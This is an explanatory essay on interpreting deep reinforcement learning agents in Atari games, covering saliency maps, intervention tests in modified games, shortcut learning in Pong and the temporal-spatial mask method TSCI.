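A simulator removes the confounding of any action that the researcher imposes, without requiring a list of confounders. If a computer decides when the car brakes, hazards no longer influence braking, and the researcher can get the crash rates of 0.06 and 0.16 by counting crashes. The researcher can also try rare actions in every situation, which satisfies positivity. Running both actions from the same saved state and following every episode to its end prevents selection by survival.

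Unnatural inputs remain a problem when the researcher alters an observation instead of an action. If we erase the brake light from the image while the car is visibly slowing down, the network might steer differently because it relied on the light, or only because the image is unnatural.

Redundant features also remain a problem. An agent may be able to detect braking from either the brake light or the car's falling speed. Hiding one might not change its actions, so an experimenter who tested each separately could conclude that the agent ignores braking. Hiding both would reveal the dependence. But the number of combinations to test grows with the number of features, as fast as the number of candidate graphs in de Haan and colleagues' search.

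The size of an effect also depends on the baseline, which is the alternative we compare against. In the first driving log, the driver's usual behaviour leads to a crash in 7% of drives. Braking on every drive lowers the risk by 1 percentage point compared with this usual behaviour, and by 10 percentage points compared with never braking. For a feature of an image, the baseline could be a blank patch, an average value or the same region from another episode, and each may give a different effect for the same agent.

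## Do saliency maps show what an agent relies on?

A popular way to find out which parts of an image matter to an agent is to blur them one at a time and measure how much its network's output changes. These measurements form a saliency map, which researchers usually display as a heat map over the image. Much of this research uses Atari 2600 video games, a standard benchmark in which the agent receives the screen image and its rewards come from the game's score.

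### How a map is made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blend each frame with a blurred copy of itself, but only around one chosen pixel (i, j):

Φ(I, i, j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the original frame, A is the blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 around it, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. In Pong, if the chosen pixel lies on the ball, the blur makes the ball's position less certain.

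The network then processes both versions of the frame. It first computes one number per action, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. If u₁, u₂, … are the logits for the original frame and u′₁, u′₂, … are those for the blurred one, the score of the region is

S = ½ [(u₁ − u′₁)² + (u₂ − u′₂)² + …]

Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 image. Their networks also estimate the value function, so they make a second map from the squared change in that estimate.

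Even the first map doesn't quite measure changes in behaviour, because its scores are based on changes in logits. Suppose the logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0. Blurring one region changes them to 3, 2 and 1, which gives a score of 1.5. The action probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Blurring another region instead changes the original logits to 1, 2 and 0, which gives a lower score of 1 but changes the agent's preferred action. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

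Gradient maps use a derivative instead of a blur to measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They are quick to compute, but the tiny changes need not resemble anything that could happen in the game, and Greydanus and colleagues found the maps hard to interpret. Object maps are made by locating whole objects, painting over each one with the background colour and measuring the change in the network's estimates of Q(s, a). This gives one score for each object, such as the ball, rather than separate scores for patches of the screen.

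All these scores can mix effects on different actions. If blurring a region changes the logits from 5, 1 and 0 to 5, 0 and 1, the region gets a score of 1, although the probability of the chosen action does not change. Action-specific maps, such as SARFA's (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), aim to score a region by its effect on the action being explained.

Blurring is an intervention on the observation at a single step, so a saliency map measures an effect on the network's output, not on the return. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. A map of one frame concerns a single action, but researchers often use it to support claims about a whole policy, such as that the agent has learned to aim.

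Testing a single step is especially limiting for agents with memory. Greydanus and colleagues studied such agents but blurred only the current frame. An agent that had followed the ball for several frames could use its memory and respond little to the blur, so the ball would get a low score even if the agent depended on it. The researchers also tried shrinking the agent's memory by 1% at each step, which changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. But as they pointed out, the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A bright region in a blur map may likewise partly reflect a close decision between actions.

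Still, Greydanus and colleagues found evidence that saliency maps can reveal a feature an agent depends on. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and wrote the expert's most probable action into a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen. For a control group, the hint pixels had random values. Both groups played at least as well as the human baselines, and their behaviour looked the same. But their maps differed clearly in all three games, because the agents with useful hints responded to the hint pixels. When 31 students compared videos of the two kinds of agent, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them.

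A saliency map is relatively easy to interpret in this case because the hint is separate from everything else on the screen and has no role in the game. When a map highlights a ball or an enemy, the viewer must also guess what the agent uses it for.

### Testing explanations by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited saliency maps as evidence. The claims came from 11 papers and all concerned Atari games. Forty offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. In one of these three, researchers added a pellet beside a route that a Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat it, which supported the suspicion that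 it had memorised its route.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper described a diver in a submarine game as "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood the diver. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim state which concepts are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from that representation, so that each part could be shown to be false.

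To test claims in this form, they distinguish three kinds of change to an image:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

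Most saliency methods use distortions. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes something relevant besides its target. Whether a change preserves the semantics depends on the claim. For example, moving a wall of bricks may be harmless for a claim about gaps in the wall but not for a claim about the bricks' position.

Atrey and colleagues made their changes in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set every part of the game's state. The game draws the altered state as usual, without smears or gray patches. They trained agents without memory on two games and made blur, gradient and object maps of the same altered states. They reasoned that if an agent had learned a concept, the maps should respond to it in the same way wherever it appeared.

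Atrey and colleagues first examined Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball get behind it and clear many bricks quickly. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks and tunnel left, and more salient when they shifted them right. Neither moving the ball and paddle left as well nor reflecting the whole scene restored the original pattern. They concluded that location confounded the apparent link between the tunnel and its saliency.

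This result undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. But it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim at them, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that learned a separate response for each part of the wall could still aim well.

The second case comes from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

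- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Each version ran for 1,000 steps, with 50 samples. All four changes altered how much reward the agent accumulated, typically because it died early, and some did more damage than others. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. For object maps, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in saliency, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.27. The article's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

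The maps correctly highlighted the displayed score, since changing it affected the agent's rewards. They did not show how the agent used the score or how much a given change would lower its rewards. The test was also closed-loop, so it measured effects that no single-frame map could.

In the third case, enemies near the player in Amidar seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency. They then moved the enemies closer or farther away. In the object maps, they found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency in the recorded frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

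Atrey and colleagues summarise the blur maps in the same way. In the recordings, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers set the distance themselves, the correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other four. So distance predicted saliency in the recordings but had little or no effect on it. Another variable that is correlated with distance, such as where in the maze the encounter takes place, may explain the correlation in the recordings.

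Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then check by experiment. Shi and colleagues, who developed a method that learns masks over whole episodes, replied that Atrey's test excludes recurrent agents, which carry a memory from step to step, and that it measures how well maps agree with human concepts.

The point about recurrent agents is correct and limits how far the results generalise. Atrey and colleagues themselves warned that repeated interventions would not work well on agents that can memorise earlier frames. But this is no reason to trust saliency maps of recurrent agents more. If anything, a map made by altering one frame is less complete when the agent can also act on earlier frames.

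The objection about human concepts is stronger, particularly for Breakout. The agent may divide the screen in ways that have nothing to do with tunnels, and a saliency map that changes when the bricks move could describe that agent accurately. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's concepts may differ from ours, but the claims they surveyed used human concepts, so a test of those claims has to use them too. The Amidar score experiment also depends much less on the agent sharing our concepts, because it compares saliency with the reward the agent collected.

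### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down and scores a point when the opponent fails to return the ball. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. The agent's saliency map highlighted little besides its own paddle, even as the ball approached. They inferred that the ball and the opponent moved so predictably that the agent hardly needed to observe them, and that the agent had overfitted to this opponent.

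Other Pong agents produced more reassuring maps. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that maps for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer could easily conclude that these agents tracked the ball and aimed it past the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues found a different explanation using agents whose decisions are easier to inspect. These agents receive a list of objects with their positions, compute relations between them, such as distances, and choose actions with a decision tree. For one Pong state, the tree based the action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This can work because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay, which makes the paddle a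 proxy for the ball. The paddle may even be more convenient to use than the ball, since the game draws the ball with a flicker.

To measure the link, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 99.6%, and two rank correlations were 99.5% and 96.4%. The link may be weaker when a strong agent plays, because it scores with shots that the opponent's paddle doesn't reach.

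They then tested trained agents in two modified games. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after returning the ball and starts again once the agent has hit it back. With the opponent invisible, both the image-based and the inspectable agents fell to about the level of random play, although the ball remained visible and moved by the same rules.

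In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) describe in more detail the collection that the modified games belong to. The source code of the Atari games is not openly available, so they change the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. For LazyEnemy, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, they hold the opponent's paddle at the height where it last hit the ball. The screen still shows two normal paddles and a ball.

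Pong scores range from −21 to 21. PPO agents scored 16.0 on average in the original game and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, where the opponent stops moving. Random play in LazyEnemy scores −20.1, so the agents kept roughly a fifth of their advantage over random play. The human players, who were few and not experts, scored −13.7 in the original game and −12.2 in LazyEnemy. They did not get worse in LazyEnemy, but the agents still played it about as well as they did.

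### Other simplified games

The same collection changes many other games. These are average scores for PPO agents and people, with a third column for agents trained on the modified game from the start:

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, modified game | Agent trained on modified game | People, original | People, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
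| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

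In most rows, as in Pong, the agent trained on the original game does worse after the change. An agent trained on the modified game does well, so the modified game is not too hard to learn.

In Kangaroo, however, the agent loses points because its source of reward is gone. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys also earns points, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that. Removing the monkeys lowers the score from 1,838 to 0. An agent trained without monkeys also scores 0, because it never comes across the reward for climbing. The drop therefore shows how the agent had been earning points, but it is not evidence that the agent mistook one feature for another.

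Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended these tests to about 30 variations of 17 games and several more training algorithms. They argue that failure in a harder game could just mean that an agent adapts poorly, so they concentrated on changes that make a game easier. To check that the modified games were easier, they recruited more than 120 people for an online study of 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a modified version for 15 minutes each. People did better in the modified version of 13 games, slightly worse in one, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a changed maze.

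The agents did far worse. IMPALA, the best of the image-based algorithms, which also uses a more complex network, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, but its average over the larger set of modified games remained above the expert human level. As expected, colour changes barely affected agents that receive lists of objects. The version with decision trees lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but all the object-based agents still had large losses in most games where the change affected how objects behaved.

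Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their results establish that high scores in the original game are a poor guide to how an agent will cope with small changes. But the failures may not all come from shortcuts, because a change that simplifies a game for people may still give a network inputs unlike any it has seen. For example, people know that a stationary car is easier to avoid than a moving one, but a network trained only on moving cars has had no reason to learn this.

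### Reliance on a feature or unfamiliar input?

As with the erased brake light, an agent that fails after a feature changes may have relied on that feature, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its network. In either case, the network's output depends on the altered pixels, so we can't tell from the failure alone which happened.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the ball are almost always at similar heights, so any frame that separates them is unusual for the agent. Positivity fails here, as it does in the logs of agents that never vary their actions. Hiding the paddle makes the image even more unusual. LazyEnemy is a better test in this respect because all the objects keep their normal appearance.

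Two of the experiments already described don't settle whether unfamiliar input caused the original agent's failure. An agent trained on LazyEnemy scores 18.1, so the game itself is not too difficult. But this agent has had plenty of practice with a stationary opponent, so its success is compatible with either explanation of the original agent's failure. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also trained an agent without any information about the opponent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as the 17.2 of an agent with full information, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. This shows that a good policy doesn't need the opponent's position. But hiding the opponent changes nothing in this agent's input, so we can't infer from its success how much an unfamiliar input would disturb another agent.

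A placebo change would be more informative. An experimenter could hide something equally conspicuous that should not matter, such as the score display, or paint over an equally large part of the background. If the agent then lost as many points as it does when the opponent is hidden, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. The experimenter could also hide the ball and leave the opponent visible. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle, it should still return many shots.

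The most informative test would check for an error whose size and direction were predicted in advance. Suppose the experimenter draws the opponent's paddle 4 pixels higher than it is. If the agent uses that paddle as a proxy for the ball, its own paddle should also end up about 4 pixels too high. If the change only disrupted the agent's play in a general way, there would be no reason to expect errors of that size and direction. A small shift also keeps the image close to what the agent encountered in training, and the experimenter can increase the shift gradually to see whether the error grows with it.

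CoinRun, a platform game, provides evidence of this directional kind. The agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe an experiment in which di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere at test time. The trained agents still ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, as we would expect if they had learned to reach the end. They could still get past the obstacles, so the change had not simply disrupted their play. Training on many levels with varying graphics did not prevent the problem, because the coin was always at the end.

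The decision trees in Pong also support the shortcut explanation, because they show the quantity that the action depends on. However, they belong to different agents from the image-based ones. Both kinds of agent fail when the opponent disappears, so they probably share a shortcut, but this doesn't prove that the image-based networks use the same rule as the trees.

Similar doubts apply to the displayed score in Amidar. The agent never saw the score count down from 3,000 in training, so an early death could result from the unfamiliar input or from the loss of a useful marker of progress. If the agent uses the score as a marker, replacing it with the score from another point in the game should make the agent play the moves it normally makes at that point.

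### Measuring saliency across training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the viewer's subjective impression of a saliency map with measurements. They label the pixels of each object in a fixed set of images and add up the saliency within each object. Averaging over the images shows how the agent's saliency is divided between objects, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong. They use "attention" to mean this saliency, not a separate mechanism in the network.

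Their main maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and distributes its value backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. They repeat their key results with gradient and blur maps, because the methods can give different results and there is no correct map to compare them with. They also use the same images for the maps at every stage of training, so if the ball's share rises between two stages, the cause must be a change in the network and not in the ball's size or contrast.

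Beylier and colleagues compared four training algorithms on Atari games and found that each had a characteristic profile. They also built custom versions of Pong to isolate the effect of the reward function. They report that the rewards affected the agents' attention and strategies, and that the profiles helped reveal unintended strategies.

Changing the reward is an intervention on training, so it can show that rewards influence the profile. It can't by itself show that the highlighted objects produce the strategy, because the reward influences both the profile and the strategy. A new reward might change both even if some of the highlighted objects have little influence on the agent's play. Beylier and colleagues accept that a profile alone cannot establish which features a policy uses, and they combine it with tests of behaviour. In Breakout, for instance, they change the colours of the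 bricks or of the score display and the wall above, then compare how well agents with different profiles play.

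## How does the temporal-spatial causal interpretation method work?

A blur map tests one region of one frame, but many agents combine several frames. To tell which way a ball is moving, for example, an agent has to compare at least two images of it. Shi and colleagues developed temporal-spatial causal interpretation (TSCI) for such agents. They train a second network on whole sequences of steps to hide as much of the agent's input as possible without changing the agent's actions, and the parts that stay visible are the explanation.

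### Two forerunners

TSCI builds on a method for explaining predictive models and on a method for explaining agents. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, explained models such as image classifiers with a score adapted from Granger causality. For each feature i, they compared the model's error with and without that feature:

Δεᵢ = error without feature i − error with all features

A positive score means the feature brought the model's output closer to the correct answer. Schwab and Karlen rescaled the scores to add up to 1 and trained a separate explanation model to predict them from the input alone. Computing the scores for N examples with p features takes N(p + 1) runs of the original model, so 1,000 images, each cut into 100 patches, would need 101,000 runs. After training, the explanation model can score a new image quickly and without the correct answer.

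Schwab and Karlen argued that Granger's assumptions hold for a deterministic model because its output comes after its inputs and depends only on them. They also stated that the scores concern only the model's predictive performance and do not indicate real-world causal relationships. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly describes the score as the causal influence of adding a feature to the model's inputs.

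*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reversed the test by hiding most of an image and leaving a small selection visible. Its network, SSINet, gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by the mask, so a value of 0 turns a pixel black. SSINet was trained on 50,000 pairs of states and the agent's actions. The loss penalises any difference between the agent's outputs on the full and masked images. It also penalises the sum of the mask values, which pushes the network to hide pixels.

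CXPlain tests whether a model needs a feature when it has all the others, while SSINet tests whether a set of pixels is enough on its own. The two tests can give different answers when features are redundant.

### The definition of temporal causality

Shi and colleagues divide the agent's input into temporal features. A temporal feature is the recent history of one component of the observation, such as a car's appearance in the last four frames. They define a set of temporal features as a cause of the agent's actions if the agent chooses better actions with all its information than without that set.

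"Better" here means closer to optimal. The error at one step is

ε(X) = L(a\*, π(X)) + α |v\* − v(X)|

X is the input, π(X) is the agent's action or its action probabilities, and a\* is the optimal action. L measures the distance between π(X) and a\*. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, L is the Euclidean distance. For a choice among a few buttons, it is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The second term compares the agent's value estimate v(X) with the optimal value v\*, with a small weight α. This term is optional because some agents do not estimate values.

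The contribution of a set of features F is the discounted sum of the differences in error over a sequence of steps:

Δ(F) = Σₜ γᵗ [ε(Xₜ without F) − ε(Xₜ)]

If Δ(F) is positive, Shi and colleagues conclude that F contains at least one cause of the actions. They aim to find a set in which every non-empty subset makes a positive contribution.

The sum covers many steps but does not follow effects through the environment. The states come from recordings, so hiding a car at step 10 cannot change where the agent's own car is at step 11. For an agent without memory, each term compares two outputs for the same recorded state. "Temporal" therefore mostly refers to how the current action depends on earlier frames that are still in the input. An agent with memory can also carry information from one step to the next, but that effect stays inside the agent.

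### Replacing the optimal action

Nobody knows the optimal action for most states of an Atari game, so these errors cannot be computed directly. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem with the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. It follows that

L(a\*, π(X without F)) − L(a\*, π(X)) ≤ L(π(X without F), π(X))

The right-hand side contains only the agent's own actions. The same reasoning works for the value estimates, so Δ(F) can never exceed

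B(F) = Σₜ γᵗ [L(π(Xₜ without F), π(Xₜ)) + α |v(Xₜ without F) − v(Xₜ)|]

B(F) cannot be negative. When it is zero, removing F leaves the agent's actions and value estimates unchanged, so Δ(F) is also zero. Shi and colleagues therefore look for the largest set of features that can be removed without raising B(F) above zero, and treat the remaining features as causal.

The inequality is correct, but B(F) measures something different from Δ(F). Suppose that the best steering angle in some state is 0, and that a driving agent steers 0.3 to the right when it sees the whole image. Leaving out the value term, removing one feature at a time might give:

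| Feature removed | Steering without it | Change in error, Δ | Change in action, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line | 0.8 right | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Billboard | 0.1 right | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reflection on the road | 0.3 left | 0 | 0.6 |

Removing the billboard improves the steering because the billboard misleads the agent. It is therefore not a cause under the definition, but the method should keep it because B is positive. Removing the reflection makes the agent steer in the opposite direction, but the error stays the same because 0.3 in either direction is equally wrong. The definition therefore doesn't count the reflection as a cause either, although removing it produces the largest change in behaviour in the table.

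B is arguably the better measure for explaining an agent. In their earlier work on SSINet, Shi and colleagues wrote that an explanation need not rely on an optimal policy, and that an agent that makes bad choices is still interpretable if we can faithfully explain them. A definition that counts only helpful features conflicts with this aim. But B measures only whether a feature changes the agent's outputs, not whether it improves the agent's decisions, so it drops the part of Granger's idea that concerned better predictions.

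### Duplicate features

Redundancy causes a second gap between the definition and the method. Suppose two frames, A and B, contain the same information, and the agent acts correctly if it has at least one of them. Removing either frame alone changes nothing, so neither makes a positive contribution by itself. Every subset of the causal set must make a positive contribution, so neither frame can belong to it, even though removing both makes the agent's actions worse.

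The derivation assumes that we can find the causal features by leaving out all the non-causal ones without increasing the error. Here, A and B are both non-causal, but leaving them both out increases the error, so no set of features can exclude every non-causal feature and also keep the error from increasing.

A trained mask can avoid this contradiction by keeping one frame, because that is enough to preserve the action. The penalty on visible pixels then favours hiding the other frame. Chance differences in training may determine which frame stays visible, so a dark area in the mask does not mean that the agent ignores what is there.

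The effects of two features can also cancel out. If a wall on the left makes the agent steer right and a wall on the right makes it steer left by the same amount, hiding both walls may leave the steering unchanged. The mask could then hide both, even though each affects the action.

Training several masks and comparing them could reveal such ambiguity. Schwab and Karlen did something similar for CXPlain by training an ensemble of explanation models on random resamples of the data. The importance estimates tended to be less accurate for pixels on which the models disagreed. If several TSCI masks kept different copies of the same information, a researcher would know not to rely on any single mask.

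### Learning the mask

An Atari agent typically receives four grayscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. That is 28,224 numbers, far too many to test every combination. Grouping neighbouring pixels into patches would reduce the number, but Shi and colleagues point out that an object moves between frames, so a fixed patch doesn't follow it. They use a neural network to produce the mask instead.

The network is a U-Net, a design that compresses an image into a summary and then expands it again to the original size. Its first half is a frozen copy of the agent's own image-processing layers. Shi and colleagues train only the second half, which they say greatly reduces overfitting and keeps the masks consistent with the agent's own representation of the image. If gₜ is the mask at step t, the loss is

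Σₜ γᵗ [L(π(gₜXₜ), π(Xₜ)) + α |v(gₜXₜ) − v(Xₜ)|] − β Σₜ ‖1 − gₜ‖₁

The first sum is B for the hidden part of the input. In the second, ‖1 − gₜ‖₁ adds up how much of each pixel the mask hides, and β sets how strongly the loss rewards hiding. Because the mask values lie between 0 and 1, this reward is equivalent to SSINet's penalty on visible pixels, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. TSCI differs from SSINet mainly in its use of sequences, the discount factor and the value term.

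The researchers first record the agent's inputs, actions and value estimates over 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each, which gives 640,000 states. They then train the mask network on these recordings by ordinary supervised learning. The agent doesn't change during either stage. Once trained, the network can quickly produce a mask for a new input without testing each region separately.

In practice, the loss allows B to stay above zero, so the agent's actions can change a little if that lets the network hide enough additional pixels. A billboard with a small effect on steering may therefore disappear. The choice of β also affects how salient a feature appears. In the racing game Enduro, the masks highlight cars in the last two frames more than in the first two, but Shi and colleagues warn that the first two may still be important.

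The value term can also make the method keep features that don't affect behaviour. A trained agent chooses actions using its action probabilities, not directly from its value estimate. If the time left on a clock changed only the value estimate, the loss would still reward keeping the clock visible.

Multiplying by a mask is an imperfect way to remove information. A car dimmed to a fifth of its brightness may still be easy for the network to locate, so a lot of information may remain even where the mask value is low. And a black object stays black whatever its mask value. Shi and colleagues encountered this problem with SSINet in the game Tennis, where an important feature was black, and solved it by adding a small value to every pixel.

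The mask's shape can carry information too. The mask network receives the full image, so it could in principle leave a patch visible on the left whenever the agent should go left. A network that plays from masked images might then respond to the patch's position, even if the patch's contents were irrelevant. Freezing the agent makes this harder because the mask network can use only patterns the agent already responds to.

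### Policies retrained on selected pixels

To compare TSCI with saliency maps, Shi and colleagues trained new policies that could see only the pixels selected by each method. The saliency methods were SARFA, blurring and gradients. Each result is the average return over five training runs. The table also includes SSINet's results from the 2020 article, which Shi and colleagues did not include in their comparison:

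| Method that selected the pixels | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 |
| SSINet (2020) | 2,755 | 2,357 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 |
| Blurring | 1,741 | 1,830 |
| Gradients | 819 | 836 |

The two articles report the same figures for blurring and gradients, so their results are probably comparable. If so, TSCI improves on SSINet by about 5% in Enduro and 7% in Seaquest. SSINet, which learned masks from single steps, already had most of TSCI's advantage over blurring. Neither article gives the spread between training runs for these figures, so it is uncertain which of the two methods is better.

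The experiment measures whether the selected pixels are sufficient for learning to play. This doesn't show how much the original agent relied on them, because a new policy can learn to use different information. In Pong, for example, the original agents could hardly play when the opponent was invisible, but a new agent can learn to play well without seeing it. A selection that left out the opponent would therefore score highly in a retraining test.

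Blurring produces coarse maps, which tend to cut off parts of small objects or include their surroundings. A policy trained on the resulting images may do badly even if the map correctly identifies the important objects.

### Matching the agent over a whole episode

Shi and colleagues also tested masks on the original agent in a closed loop, so any change in the agent's actions affected what it saw next. They started two runs from the same initial state and gave the agent complete frames in one run and masked frames throughout the other.

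Shi and colleagues compared three training objectives with the same mask network. The first was TSCI's, which treats a sequence as one training example. The second was CXPlain's, modified with the triangle inequality so that it did not need optimal actions. The third was a standard imitation objective, which trains the masked agent to choose the original agent's action. The second and third used separate state-action pairs, and the researchers added a value term to both to make the comparison fairer.

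With all three objectives, the masked agent earned on average at least as much as the unmasked agent. The two runs matched most closely with TSCI, which had the smallest differences in action probabilities and value estimates at corresponding steps, and the smallest undiscounted sum of B over the run. The results are averages over seven episodes.

TSCI's lower B is unsurprising, since TSCI is trained to minimise a discounted version of B. The other two measures are more independent of the training objective, but one of them, which Shi and colleagues call state matching error, compares only value estimates. Two completely different states with the same estimated value would have an error of zero.

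It is also unclear why training on sequences helped. Once the triangle inequality replaces the optimal action, CXPlain's objective compares the same kinds of outputs as TSCI's. For an agent without memory, putting these comparisons in a sequence changes only how much weight each step receives and which examples the network processes together. But the agent that Shi and colleagues describe has a recurrent layer, so training on sequences may have worked better because it gave the agent's memory a realistic history. Comparing the objectives on an agent without a recurrent layer would test this.

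The mask network learns only from states that the unmasked agent visited. Small errors in the masked agent's actions can take it to states the mask was not trained on, as happened to the imitation learners that copied a brake light. The return did not fall in these games, although differences between the runs show that the masked agent took a somewhat different course.

In some cases the masked agent got a higher return than the original. Shi and colleagues had found the same with SSINet in Duckietown, a driving simulator, where the masked agent had a higher average return on nine of ten maps. They concluded that the masks filter out irrelevant information. But if hiding the background raises an agent's return, the background was affecting its actions for the worse. An accurate explanation of how this agent drives therefore has to include the background, even though it may be irrelevant to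 driving well.

### Hiding parts of the stacked frames

Shi and colleagues examined the role of time more directly by blacking out parts of the four frames in an agent's input. Frame 1 is the oldest and frame 4 the current one. They left the agent unchanged, let it play with the altered input and measured its average return:

| Frames partly blacked out | Effect on return |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | No obvious loss |
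| 4 alone | Larger loss than for any single earlier frame |
| 3 and 4 | Clear loss, but no collapse |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Loss, but no collapse |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Close to collapse |
| All four | Close to collapse |

Unlike the learned masks and the retrained policies, this experiment measures an effect on the original agent's return. It also shows why testing one frame at a time can mislead. Blacking out parts of frame 3 alone makes no obvious difference, but when frame 4 is already altered, it lowers the return further. The agent can apparently get some of the same information from either frame.

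Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent depends on both the current frame and the relation between frames, which they call temporal dependence. The relation between frames contains information about movement, such as another car's speed. However, some of the comparisons change both how many frames the agent sees and how soon it sees them. The stack moves forward at each step, so the current frame moves from position 4 to position 3 one step later. Blacking out only position 4 therefore delays information by one step without removing it. Blacking out positions 3 and 4 delays it by two steps. Blacking out position 2 as well delays it by three steps and leaves only one intact frame, so the resulting collapse could come from the missing movement information, the longer delay or both.

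The results with only one intact frame help separate these explanations. The agent loses some return but keeps playing when only the current frame is intact, while its performance nearly collapses when only the oldest is. The agent cannot compare two intact frames in either case, so much of the difference must come from how recent the information is.

The damage could also come from unfamiliar input, because the agent had never seen frames with black areas. Shi and colleagues argue that losing the background cannot explain the damage, since the agent did well when learned masks hid the background. But those masks were trained specifically to leave the agent's actions unchanged, so a black area with a different shape could still disturb the network. A placebo change to the background, like the one suggested for Pong, would be a better control.

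They then trained a new mask network for each condition. When frame 3 or 4 was partly blacked out, the masks highlighted more of the earlier frames, which Shi and colleagues interpret as the agent shifting its attention. This change in the masks fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because a mask can't recover anything from a blacked-out area and can only draw on what remains.

### Agents with and without stacked frames

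A recurrent agent could in principle receive one frame at a time and keep the earlier ones in memory. To test whether such agents still need stacked frames, Shi and colleagues trained four recurrent agents with inputs of one, two, three and four frames, respectively. They also trained an agent without a recurrent layer. All results are averages over five training runs.

The recurrent agent performed poorly with a single frame, and the agents improved with more frames. Replacing the recurrent layer with an ordinary one did not significantly reduce performance. The single-frame agent's masks highlighted almost only the current frame, where even the background was more prominent than the lane lines in earlier frames. With stacked frames, the masks also highlighted earlier frames in the same stack.

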